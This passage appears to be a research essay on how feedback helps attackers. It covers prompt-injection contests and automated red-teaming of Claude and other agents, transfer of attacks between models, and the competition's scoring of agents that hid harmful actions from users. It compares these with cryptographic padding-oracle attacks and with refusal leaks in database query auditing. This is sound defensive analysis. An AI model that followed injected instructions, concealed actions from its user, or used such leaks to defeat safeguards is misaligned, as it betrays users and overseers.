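The attackers could see almost nothing. According to the contest's website, hackmyclaw (2026), a failed email would get no reply and would only appear in a public log of senders, times and subject lines. The assistant could send email, but it was instructed not to do so without its owner's approval. It also checked its inbox only every few hours. Contestants therefore could not tell an email that the assistant had dismissed at once from one that had almost worked.

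*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes mostly one-shot attempts, along with one person who sent 20 variations in four minutes. Most people don't seem to have tried to learn anything about the assistant. Irarrázaval expects more trouble from a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with it, because each reply gives the attacker information.

All 6,000 attempts failed. If they were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of 0.05% or more would have given at least a 95% chance of one or more successes. But all the emails went to the same assistant, with the same instructions and the same secret, so they tested only one scenario. In the simple model of the Opus 4.5 results, an attacker would still fail in more than a third of scenarios after 6,000 attempts, but would usually succeed in the others within about a dozen.

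Around the 500th email, the assistant also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise, a clue that an ordinary inbox wouldn't provide. It began skipping messages that looked like further attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Earlier failed attempts may therefore have made later ones harder. Willison concludes that developers' training has made these attacks much more difficult, but still advises against relying on it where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

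### Learning before the attack begins

Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the latest ones, with 200 attempts in each of the same scenarios. Because the training takes place before the first query to the new model, the results mostly show how much an attacker gains from practicing on earlier models, although Anthropic presents this as a test of adaptive attackers.

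In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 27. Successes were even more concentrated in a similar test of computer use, where Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken nine of the 14 scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes fell in one.

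Computer use had been much more vulnerable a few months earlier. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards on, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded against the same model.

Then Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for coding, for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks. Anthropic reports both versions in September, with the same 200 attempts per scenario:

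| Model, with reasoning on and injection filters off | Older Shade: attempts | Older Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker was more likely to succeed in one average attempt than the older attacker was in 200. The extra training helped the attacker far more than the extra attempts did.

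The stronger attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic regards the test as highly permissive rather than representative of realistic attacks. The safety filter also makes the models harder to compare, because it redirected about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's test were on responses from Opus 4.8, and none were on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks on Opus 5 succeeded against both the model itself and its substitute.

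Anthropic's probes are separate filters that check whatever the agent reads for injected instructions. Turning them on reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. This fivefold reduction matters a great deal if a victim will face only one attempt, but it may make no difference if the attacker can make 200.

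A perfect score shows resistance only to the attacks in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in July. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a set of 110 scenarios, using attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks succeeded in seven scenarios with Opus 5's safeguards off, and in none with its strongest safeguards on.

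### People who could see the responses

Gray Swan's competition comes closest to measuring adaptation, because its 464 participants could read each response and try again. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report per-attempt success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates understate how often the agents took the harmful action, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent also concealed the action in its final reply to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. But most of the models ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to attack.

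The participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37. An attacker who could choose among scenarios would have a success rate much higher than 0.5% against Opus 4.5, but one who needed a particular outcome might never succeed.

Total successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with total attempts. If people had learned from failure, the line might have curved upward. Its straightness is weak evidence against learning, though, because it combines hundreds of people who could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked. Learning could be hidden if beginners joined as others improved, or if skilled contestants moved on to harder scenarios. The line also doesn't measure the chance that one attacker succeeds within k attempts, because it counts everyone's successes.

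Some contestants appear to have learned from their successes. Against a few models, successes came faster for a while, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. One contestant contributed a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Learning from success helps someone who attacks many targets or practises on another copy of the agent, but not an attacker with a single target who has so far only failed.

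After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones but not the reverse.

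Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks on robust models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how language models follow instructions. They may be right, but differences in scenario difficulty could explain part of the pattern. The attacks on Opus 4.5 come only from the minority of scenarios in which somebody broke it, and other models are probably easier to break in those scenarios too. A fairer test would compare attacks on more and less robust models within the same scenarios. Contestants could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

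### Isolating what feedback adds

None of these results shows how much attackers learned from failed attempts, because a success curve also reflects differences between scenarios. Hard scenarios flatten the curve, which can hide the steepening that learning causes.

Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time with one attempt and 40% with ten. These rates don't show whether the attacker learned from the failed attempts. If every attempt in every scenario has an independent 5% chance, the attacker would reach 40% without learning anything. But if half the scenarios are immune and the first attempt has a 10% chance in the others, ten attempts without learning would succeed in only 33% of scenarios overall. To reach 40%, the attacker must have used the failures to raise their chance of success within ten attempts from 65% to 80% in the vulnerable half. Hiding the outcomes would help the defender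 only in this second case.

Without learning from earlier attempts, an attacker's success rate over k attempts can't exceed k times that of the best single attempt, so a rate above this blind-search bound would reveal learning. None of the benchmark curves exceeds the bound, and none should, because an attacker with a fixed list of attacks can't use feedback. The success rate against Opus 4.5 at ten attempts was 33.6%, and it would have to be above 47% to exceed the bound even if the average attack were the best available. The rates against Fable 5.1 come much closer, at about k times the rate for an average attempt, but the bound depends on the best attack, which presumably works more often.

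Attackers failed 6,000 times in the email challenge, where they saw nothing, and broke every model in the competition, where they saw everything. At the rate attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in the competition, 6,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes. What attackers could see may not be the reason for the difference, because the challenge also used a newer model, a single scenario and an agent that had noticed it was under attack, and any of these could explain it.

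A proper comparison would vary only the feedback. Equally skilled and prepared attackers would face the same agent in the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts. Some would see the real outcome of each attempt. Others would see nothing, or outcomes from unrelated attempts, so they would still revise their attacks but without useful information. A further group would repeat their best opening attack. The difference in success between attackers with and without real feedback, measured in each scenario, would show how much the feedback helps.

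Kaneko and Baldwin ran a similar experiment, varying how much information their attacks received, but they tested language models in conversation rather than agents using tools, and every attack received at least the model's reply. A future competition could run the experiment on agents by hiding the responses from a random half of its contestants.

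## What did cryptography learn from systems that only said accept or reject?

The effect of feedback is easier to isolate in cryptography than in tests of agents, because an attacker has practically no chance of guessing an encrypted message blindly. If they recover it by querying a server, they must have learned it from the server's answers.

Since 1998, researchers have shown several times that attackers need only one bit per query, such as whether the server accepted or rejected a message. Software developers first tried to hide that bit, but the attacks kept coming back until designers changed the systems that produced it.

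### How one-bit answers reveal a message

RSA is a public-key cipher, so anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In the 1990s, web browsers used RSA to send a server a random secret, from which both sides derived the keys for the rest of the connection. This was part of SSL, the protocol that became TLS (Transport Layer Security) and now protects most web traffic.

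The browser padded the secret using a standard called PKCS #1, then encrypted it. The padded message contained, in order, the bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and the secret. The server decrypted each message it received and returned an error if the result did not have this format.

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that an attacker can decrypt an intercepted message by learning only whether a server accepts or rejects messages derived from it. RSA lets anyone multiply an encrypted number by a number of their choice without decrypting it. The attacker sends the server many such multiples. When the server accepts one, the attacker learns the first two bytes of the decrypted multiple, which confines it to a narrow range. Because the attacker knows the multiplier, this also narrows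 the range of possible values for the original message. After enough accepted multiples, only one possible value remains.

The attacker never learns the private key and doesn't need it. SSL also required the browser to prove later in the exchange that it knew the secret. The attacker would have failed that test, but by then the server had already revealed whether the format was valid.

Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about a million queries for a 1,024-bit key. His tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and 2 million. Nearly all of the estimated queries are spent finding the first three numbers with the right format. By his estimate, about one random number in 364,000 has that format, so finding three takes about 1.09 million queries. Recovering the rest of the message then takes about 11,000 more.

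The early queries resemble the right-or-wrong game, since the answer is almost always "wrong" and carries about 0.00005 bits. After a few acceptances, the attacker can choose multiples that have a good chance of having the right format. Halving the remaining range then takes about 11 queries, which is much closer to the higher-or-lower game.

The next version of PKCS #1 introduced a different padding scheme, OAEP (optimal asymmetric encryption padding), to stop this attack. OAEP scrambles the message and adds an integrity check, which an altered message should fail. But the server first checked whether the decrypted number was small enough to be a padded message. In *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (2001), Manger pointed out that an attacker who can tell which check failed learns whether the number is above or below a threshold.

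This is almost exactly the higher-or-lower game. Manger calculated that the attack needs about 1,100 queries for a 1,024-bit key and about 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key. Wherever the two failures looked different, attacking the replacement padding took about a thousandth as many queries as attacking the old padding. Each answer was still a single bit, but the two possible answers were now almost equally likely, so each query revealed more on average.

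A year later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* extended the idea to ciphers in which both sides share a secret key. These ciphers encrypt a message in blocks of, say, eight bytes. In CBC (cipher block chaining) mode, the sender combines each block with the encrypted block before it. An attacker who alters one encrypted block therefore changes the next decrypted block in a predictable way.

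A message has to fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender adds padding at the end: one byte with the value 1, two bytes with the value 2, and so on. If a server reveals whether the padding was valid, an attacker can use that to decrypt a block one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values and takes 128 queries on average, so an eight-byte block takes 1,024. Guessing the whole block at once would be hopeless, because it has about 18 billion billion possible values.

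Small answers add up in these attacks for two reasons. The message stays the same between queries, so whatever the attacker has learned about it remains true. The cipher's structure also lets the attacker test part of the message, or a range of values, without guessing the whole thing.

### One error message for every failure

The obvious defence is to return the same error whatever went wrong, but this was far from standard practice in 1998. Bleichenbacher reports that Hal Finney examined three SSL servers for him. One checked only the padding format. Another made further checks but sent a different alert for each kind of failure, which left it open to attack. Only the third made every check without revealing which one had failed.

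TLS 1.0, which followed in 1999, had a more ambitious countermeasure. A server that found bad padding was supposed to generate a random secret and continue, so the connection would fail at a later step, just as it would for any attacker who didn't know the real secret.

The OAEP standard also called for identical error messages, but Manger thought many programs would still reveal which check had failed. A capital letter or a missing full stop would be enough to distinguish two messages. Even if the messages matched, the system's logs might record the real reason, and many more people can usually read the logs than can use the private key. An attacker could also request an unsupported algorithm, which the server might notice only after the first check had succeeded. Failures at different stages also take different amounts of time, and Manger noted that an attacker could add enough data to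 be processed between the two checks to measure the difference with a wristwatch.

He also mentions that a vague error gives developers, support staff and users less information when something has really gone wrong.

CBC encryption in TLS went through the same cycle. TLS attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each message, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The recipient recomputes the tag to check that the message hasn't been altered. After Vaudenay's attack, TLS software began to send the same error for bad padding and a bad tag. TLS also encrypted its error messages and ended the session after the first failure, which forced the two sides to agree on a new key. Vaudenay called such a system a "bomb oracle" because a wrong guess destroys it. He expected it to leave an attacker with only a small chance of success, such as 1 in 256 for guessing the last byte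 of a block. In the version of TLS for mobile phones, errors were unencrypted and usually didn't end the session, though some phones limited the number of errors allowed.

In 2003, Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues got around all of these obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*. The server checked the tag only if the padding was valid, so it rejected bad padding sooner. On a local network, responses took an average of 21.6 milliseconds for bad padding and 23.6 for a bad tag. Individual times varied by nearly as much as the gap between the averages, so the attacker had to combine several measurements.

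Ending the session didn't help much either, because the attacker wanted an email password, and the email program, Outlook Express, logged in every few minutes and sent the same password each time. With five mail folders, it opened 60 sessions an hour without prompting from the attacker.

Canvel and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need 4,239 sessions for a 50% chance of recovering eight random bytes. If the eight bytes were a password from a dictionary of 712,786 words, 166 sessions were enough, so the attacker's prior knowledge of passwords reduced the number of sessions by 96%. They concluded that an attacker close to the server could typically intercept a password in under an hour.

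The designers of TLS 1.1 and 1.2 then told developers to check a tag even when the padding was bad, so that bad padding and a bad tag would take about equally long to reject. They acknowledged that a small timing difference would remain, but didn't believe it was large enough to exploit. Another research team noticed the same difference and dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson exploited a timing difference of a few hundred processor clock cycles, well under a millionth of a second. From the same local network as the target, they could recover a block of text using about 8.4 million sessions, or about 520,000 if the text used only 64 different characters, as web login cookies often do. They estimated that an attacker with malware running in the victim's browser would need only 8,192 sessions for each byte of a cookie.

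Adding random delays doesn't stop such an attack, AlFardan and Paterson explain on their website, because the attacker can take more measurements and average the delays out. They didn't consider the attack in its existing form a significant danger to ordinary users, because it required a determined attacker close to the target. Software developers still released patches to remove the timing difference.

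Many servers still had the flaw in RSA padding. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, scanned the million most popular websites in November 2017 and found about 2.8% of them vulnerable. These included 27 of the top 100, among them Facebook and PayPal. Some servers sent different alerts for valid and invalid padding, as in 1998. Others sent the right alert twice, closed the connection abruptly or left the attacker waiting until it timed out.

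To prove that their attack worked, Böck, Somorovsky and Young used Facebook's server to sign a message with the company's private key. The message, quoted in *The ROBOT Attack*, was "We hacked Facebook with a Bleichenbacher Oracle". Facebook changed its servers within a week, but the researchers found that they could still distinguish the two kinds of failure by leaving out the last part of the exchange. Facebook needed another week to fix that.

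The number of queries an attacker needed depended on which errors a server revealed. Böck and colleagues cite an improved version of the 1998 attack that takes about 10,000 queries on average against the most revealing servers and 18 million against the least. A server that also rejects messages for other formatting faults helps the attacker less, because it rejects some multiples that begin with the right two bytes.

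| Attack | What the attacker could tell | Queries | Message bits per query | Fix that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher, 1998 | Whether the padding format was right | About 1 million | 0.001 | OAEP; in TLS, a random secret instead of an error |
| Manger, 2001 | Whether a number was above a threshold | About 1,100 | 0.9 | A rule against differences in errors or timing |
| Vaudenay, 2002 | Whether the padding was valid | 1,024 per 8-byte block | 0.06 | One error for bad padding and bad tags |
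| AlFardan and Paterson, 2013 | Which failures took slightly longer | About 8.4 million per block | 0.00002 | More uniform timing, then authenticated encryption |
| Böck and colleagues, 2017 | The same as in 1998, from connection behaviour | 10,000 to 18 million | 0.1 to 0.00006 | Patches, and advice to disable RSA encryption |

The fourth column divides the length of the recovered message by the number of queries, assuming 1,024-bit RSA keys and a 16-byte block for the 2013 attack. Every answer had two possible values, yet the most efficient attack recovered about 60,000 times as much per query as the least efficient.

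The column also shows that hiding the answer made attacks harder. Recovering one bit from CBC encryption took 16 queries in 2002 and about 65,000 sessions in 2013. Böck and colleagues attribute the low overall rate of vulnerable websites in 2017 to the correct implementation of the countermeasure in OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software. Uniform errors can work when specialists write the code once and most people use it.

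But the countermeasures were hard to get right, and each new version of TLS had longer instructions for them. The random secret in TLS 1.0 created a new timing clue, because the server generated a random number only if the padding was bad. As recently as 2023, Kario broke several RSA implementations in *Everlasting ROBOT* using only their decryption times. A server that processes good and bad messages differently has to conceal that difference in everything it does afterwards, including software that other people wrote.

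### Security against an attacker who has the oracle

Cryptographers already had a definition of security that made no assumption about hiding. Security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, which Charles Rackoff and Dan Simon defined in the early 1990s, is a demand that a cipher stay secure even if the attacker can have almost anything decrypted. (A ciphertext is an encrypted message.)

The definition takes the form of a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext, before or after this, and may choose each one in the light of earlier answers. At the end, the attacker guesses which message the referee encrypted. Their advantage is

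advantage = |P(correct guess) − ½|.

A cipher is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage noticeably above zero.

Before 1998, this demand could seem excessive, since no sensible server gives strangers decrypted messages. Bleichenbacher notes that people often considered failure to meet it only a theoretical weakness. His attack showed that the demand mattered in practice, because a server that reveals far less than a full decryption can be almost as useful to an attacker.

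Even this definition has a gap. The oracle in the game returns either a decrypted message or a single "invalid", so a proof of security covers only an attacker who sees those results. OAEP came with such a proof, but Manger's attacker also sees why a message was invalid. In 2011, Paterson and two colleagues proved that the way TLS used CBC was secure, assuming attackers couldn't tell why decryption failed. Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson showed that existing TLS software didn't meet that assumption, so the proof was correct but didn't apply to that software.

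### Removing the answer

The lasting fixes changed the design so that there was no longer a revealing difference to hide.

One lesson was to use authenticated encryption, which encrypts a message and adds a tag that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered it. In the safest arrangement, the sender computes the tag from the encrypted message, and the recipient checks it before doing anything else. TLS instead computed the tag first, then added padding and encrypted everything, so a server had to decrypt a message and examine its padding before it could tell whether the message was genuine. In the ImperialViolet blog post *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013), the cryptographer Adam Langley identifies this order as the underlying mistake.

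When the server checks the tag first, an attacker who alters a message already knows that the server will reject it, so the rejection gives them no information. The server can even report that the tag was wrong, as long as the time it takes to compare tags doesn't reveal how much of a forged tag was right. The remaining risk is that the attacker guesses a valid tag. With an ideal 128-bit tag, an attacker who tried a billion forgeries a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of getting one accepted.

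In 2002, Vaudenay had already recommended checking a message's authenticity before checking its padding. He had also shown that several smaller changes would fail, including moving the padding to the start of the message and encrypting everything twice. But widely used designs are slow to replace. In January 2013, a survey cited by AlFardan and Paterson found that only 11.4% of 200,000 websites supported TLS 1.2, the first version to offer dedicated authenticated encryption.

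TLS 1.3 removed the RSA oracle by no longer using RSA to transport secrets. Instead, the browser and the server agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which each contributes a fresh random value and neither sends the secret, even encrypted. The server may still sign messages with RSA, but it no longer decrypts a padded secret, so it has no padding errors to reveal.

But a safe new version doesn't protect a server that still supports the old one. Böck and colleagues explain that an attacker can use any vulnerable server to attack connections to a secure server with the same RSA key. In 2017, for example, WhatsApp's main website was secure, but several of its other servers were vulnerable and held a certificate that was also valid for the main site. Böck and colleagues therefore recommended disabling RSA encryption altogether. The internet company Cloudflare told them that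 only about 1% of its connections still used RSA encryption. One discontinued line of Cisco devices supported no other option, so there was no secure way to use them for TLS.

Some software still has to decrypt messages in the old format, so Red Hat, where Kario works, added implicit rejection to its cryptographic software. If the padding is bad, the decryption function returns a random-looking message instead of an error. It derives this message from the ciphertext and the private key, so the same bad ciphertext always gives the same result. The calling program continues with a useless key, and the connection fails later.

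Implicit rejection resembles the countermeasure in TLS 1.0, except that the cryptographic library, rather than the application, substitutes a random value. The library had to take this over because the leak had moved outside it. In many programming languages, a decryption error interrupts the program, and Red Hat couldn't remove that behaviour without changing other people's applications. Implicit rejection works because a genuine session key also looks random, so neither the application nor an attacker can recognise the substitute by looking at it.

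### How far the comparison with agents goes

An attacker who queries an AI agent has some of the same advantages as one who queries a web server. Everyone who uses a given version of a model queries the same trained system, so what an attacker learns from it stays useful until the developer changes something. Each query takes little effort, although an agent responds more slowly than a web server. An agent's failures, like a server's, can have different causes.

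A developer could make an agent give the same refusal whatever its reason for refusing. Past attacks in cryptography suggest that the reasons would still produce other visible differences, such as in the time taken, the tools the agent had already used, or the log that many agents show their users. An agent built from several companies' components has many places where such differences could arise. That is a reason to test for these leaks, but it doesn't show how much they would help an attacker.

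The query counts from cryptography don't apply to AI agents. An eight-byte block contains at most 64 unknown bits, and the cipher's mathematics determines how many each answer can reveal. Nobody knows how many bits an attacker needs to find a working prompt. Thousands of prompts may work, and the attacker needs only one.

This makes an agent easier to attack blindly but harder to learn from. An attacker who makes a million blind guesses at an eight-byte block has less than one chance in 10 trillion of being right, so the attack fails if the server's answers reveal nothing. Against an agent whose best blind prompt works once in 1,000 tries, an attacker may still get through within a few hundred attempts. Making all failures look the same can therefore protect a cipher completely, but it can only reduce an attacker's chance of success against an agent to that of blind attempts.

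However, prompts lack the exact structure that made the cryptographic attacks so efficient. An attacker who multiplies an RSA message by seven knows exactly what will happen to it, but there is no comparable rule for how rewording a prompt changes an agent's behaviour.

The comparison with cryptography is closest when an agent holds a fixed secret, such as a password in its instructions, which an attacker may be able to confirm piece by piece. It is weaker for jailbreaks and prompt injections, where there is no single hidden message for the attacker to recover from the answers.

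Noise in the timing attacks only slowed the attacker down, but an agent's randomness can also help an attacker who repeats a prompt, as in CAISI's tests. A properly authenticated server, by contrast, rejects the same altered message every time.

Honest users also cause more false alarms with agents than with cryptographic servers. A working browser almost never sends a message with a bad tag, so a server can end the session at the first failure and inconvenience hardly anyone. But honest users make requests that agents refuse, and their inboxes contain plenty of text that looks like instructions, so an agent that shut down at the first suspicious input would be of little use.

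Agents also have no equivalent of chosen-ciphertext security. Cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do and, for some ciphers, prove that doing it would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be hard. There is no such exact definition of a harmful reply or of an action that goes against the user's wishes. A developer can test an agent against many attacks, but can't prove a limit on what untried attacks could achieve.

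The design changes that worked in cryptography only partly transfer to AI agents. An agent could check a digital signature before reading an email, as a server checks a tag before decrypting. A valid signature would show who sent the email and that nobody had altered it, but a genuine sender can still write a malicious message. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the authorised user. A tag also works because the recipient wants to discard everything that fails the check, whereas people want agents to read web pages and emails from strangers.

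Implicit rejection transfers least well to agents. A session key is supposed to look random, so a random substitute passes for a real one. But an agent's answer or completed refund has to be useful to whoever requested it, and an attacker can often check whether it is. A misleading reply would have to be both plausible and harmless, and an honest user who received one by mistake might act on it.

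The decision to drop RSA key transport is more practical to copy, because a developer can remove an operation that an attacker would exploit. If software outside the model prevents an agent from emailing anyone but its owner, every attempt to make it email a stranger fails, whatever the prompt. The attacker can predict that result, so it reveals nothing about which wording might have worked. The restriction has to be in the software, unlike in Irarrázaval's email challenge, where the assistant could send messages and was only instructed not to do so without approval. Removing an operation also takes it away from the user, and an agent that can't email strangers can't do many of the things people want an agent for.

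## What does the theory of database query auditing say about refusals?

Hospitals, employers and census offices hold records that researchers want to study in bulk. A statistical database lets a user ask for a count, total, average or maximum over a group of people, but has to keep each person's value secret. That is difficult because a user can work out a person's value by combining answers that are harmless separately. Denning and Schlorer give an example in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), where an engineering department has one female professor. A user who gets the total salary of all the professors and the total for the men can subtract to find hers.

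The database therefore has to refuse some queries. A query auditor is a program that decides which ones, usually by checking each new query against those already answered. For decades, researchers who designed auditors worried that answers could reveal private information but overlooked that refusals could too. Their eventual solution also shows when an AI agent can refuse a request without helping an attacker.

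### Refusing questions about small groups

The simplest rule is to refuse any query about fewer than k people. If the database holds n people, it must also refuse queries about more than n − k, because a user could subtract the answer from the total for everyone. This rule needs no record of earlier queries.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed how little the rule protects. They imagine a college with 12 employees and a database that answers only queries about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the database refuses to give the total salary for that group. But a user can ask for the total salary of the men, which is $104,000, and then for the total salary of the men and the female computer science professors together, which is $119,000. The database answers both queries because the groups have seven and eight members.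 The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

Here the men serve as a tracker, a group that a user adds to a forbidden group to make it large enough to ask about. For a small group C and a tracker T, the general formula is

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T).

Together, the first two totals count the members of C twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the other two removes everyone once, which leaves the total for C. A similar formula works when C contains nearly everyone.

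Any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can be the tracker, and the same tracker works against every person in the database. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation in which more than 99% of the possible groups often qualify if all characteristics are equally common. A user can therefore find one by guessing.

Raising k doesn't solve the problem. When k is more than a quarter of n, no single group can serve as a general tracker, but an attacker can use a suitable pair of groups instead, with at most seven queries, until k reaches a third of n. With k that high, the database refuses most group sizes. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits on group size could make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

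### Limiting how far queries overlap

Trackers work because the user can ask about two groups that are almost identical. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied a rule against this. Every query must ask for the total over exactly k people, and no two queries may have more than r people in common. If the user already knows l of the values, they proved that finding another takes at least

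1 + (k − l − 1)/r

queries. To isolate one person's value, the user has to cancel out all the other unknown values in the first query. Each of those people must therefore appear again in a later query, and no later query can include more than r of them.

With groups of 100, an overlap of at most one person and no prior knowledge, an attacker needs at least 100 queries. Dobkin and colleagues also constructed an attack that needs 199, so the bound is within a factor of two of the true minimum. An auditor that enforced the overlap rule and stopped answering after 99 queries would be guaranteed to block any attacker without prior knowledge.

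Inside knowledge can make an attack much shorter, and the auditor has no way of knowing which users have it. In another example from Dobkin and colleagues, a database of nine political donors reveals only the totals for groups of three, such as everyone in one industry or region. A steel company in the Northeast knows that it gave $60,000. It asks for the sugar industry's total, $120,000, and the Northeast's total, $90,000. Two of the three sugar donors are also in the Northeast, so their gifts cancel out when the company subtracts the second total from the first, which leaves $30,000. The company adds back its own $60,000 and learns that the third sugar donor gave $90,000.

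Releasing medians instead of totals doesn't help much either. Dobkin and colleagues proved that, if no overlap rule applies, a user can find someone's exact value with about 1.5 times as many median queries as there are people in each group.

### Checking each query against the history

A more flexible auditor keeps the full history and works out what the answers reveal together. *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes offline and online versions of this check. Offline auditing examines a finished list of queries and answers to find out whether they have already exposed anyone. Online auditing decides whether to answer each query as it arrives. An obvious way to build an online auditor is to run the offline check on the history plus the new answer, and refuse if the check finds a leak.

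The difficulty of the check depends on the data. If the values can be any numbers and users ask only for totals, each answer is a linear equation, and an auditor can use ordinary algebra to check whether the equations determine anyone's value. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proposed such an auditor, Audit Expert, in 1982. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, using it on live queries seemed practical only for small databases.

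Queries for a maximum need a different check. Suppose the higher of Ann's and Bob's values is 9, and the higher of Ann's and Carl's is 4. Ann's value can't be above 4, so Bob's must be 9. In general, a person's value can't exceed the lowest maximum reported for the groups they belong to. If only one member of a group could have the group's maximum, the answers reveal that member's value.

Yes-or-no data is harder to audit than it looks. Shmatikov gives an example with four people, whose secret values are 1 for yes or 0 for no:

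x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1.

The last two equations make x and y equal. They can't both be 1, because the first total would then be at least 2, so x and y are 0, and w and z are 1. If the values could be any numbers, these totals would not reveal anyone's value.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2003), in *Auditing Boolean attributes*, proved that deciding whether a set of totals exposes anyone's yes-or-no value is coNP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no fast method can always get it right. They also found a test that may reject safe sets of queries but never approves unsafe ones. It approves a set of queries if each person has a counterpart with the opposite value who belongs to exactly the same queried groups. Swapping the two values would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal which person has which.

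### When the refusal gives the answer away

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) identifies a flaw in the obvious design for an online auditor. The auditor checks what its answers reveal but not what its refusals reveal, and the user sees both.

Shmatikov's slides include an example from Nissim. A user asks for the total of three people's values and gets 15. The user then asks for the maximum. The auditor checks the data, finds that the answer would reveal one person's value, and refuses.

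The refusal lets the user work out all three of the values it was meant to protect. The maximum can't be below 5, or the total would be less than 15. If it were above 5, the auditor would have answered, because many different sets of values would fit both answers and nobody's value would be certain. The maximum must therefore be exactly 5, which means that all three values are 5.

Three values will rarely be equal, but an attacker can get revealing refusals much more often by asking only for maxima. Suppose everyone's value is different. The attacker asks for the highest value among four people, then among three of them. If one of those three has the highest value, both answers are the same and the auditor can safely give the second. If the fourth person has it, a lower second answer would reveal that person's value, so the auditor refuses. But the attacker can infer from the refusal that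 the first answer is the fourth person's value.

If nothing else is known about the values, this happens in a quarter of groups. In the others, the attacker can leave out another person and ask about the remaining two, and the auditor refuses a third of the time. The attacker learns one person's exact value in half of the groups, or one person in eight across the whole database, using fewer than three queries per group on average. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis (2006) notes that some earlier proposed auditors would let an attacker compromise a large fraction of the people in the data.

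A refusal can also reveal protected values when combined with a later answer. In another example from Shmatikov, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a value to within one unit. It refuses to give the total of the first two values, so the user knows that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for the total of the second and third values. The auditor ignores its earlier refusal and answers 50. The second value therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50.

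*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes calculating everything each refusal reveals and taking it into account in later decisions. That would prevent the answer of 50. In the example with three 5s, the refusal itself exposes everyone immediately, so the auditor would also have to check what a refusal would reveal before making it.

### Refusals that the user could have predicted

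Kenthapadi and colleagues propose that the auditor decide whether to refuse using only what the user already knows. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has only the earlier queries, the earlier answers and the new query could work out whether it will refuse. The user could do this without contacting the database, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

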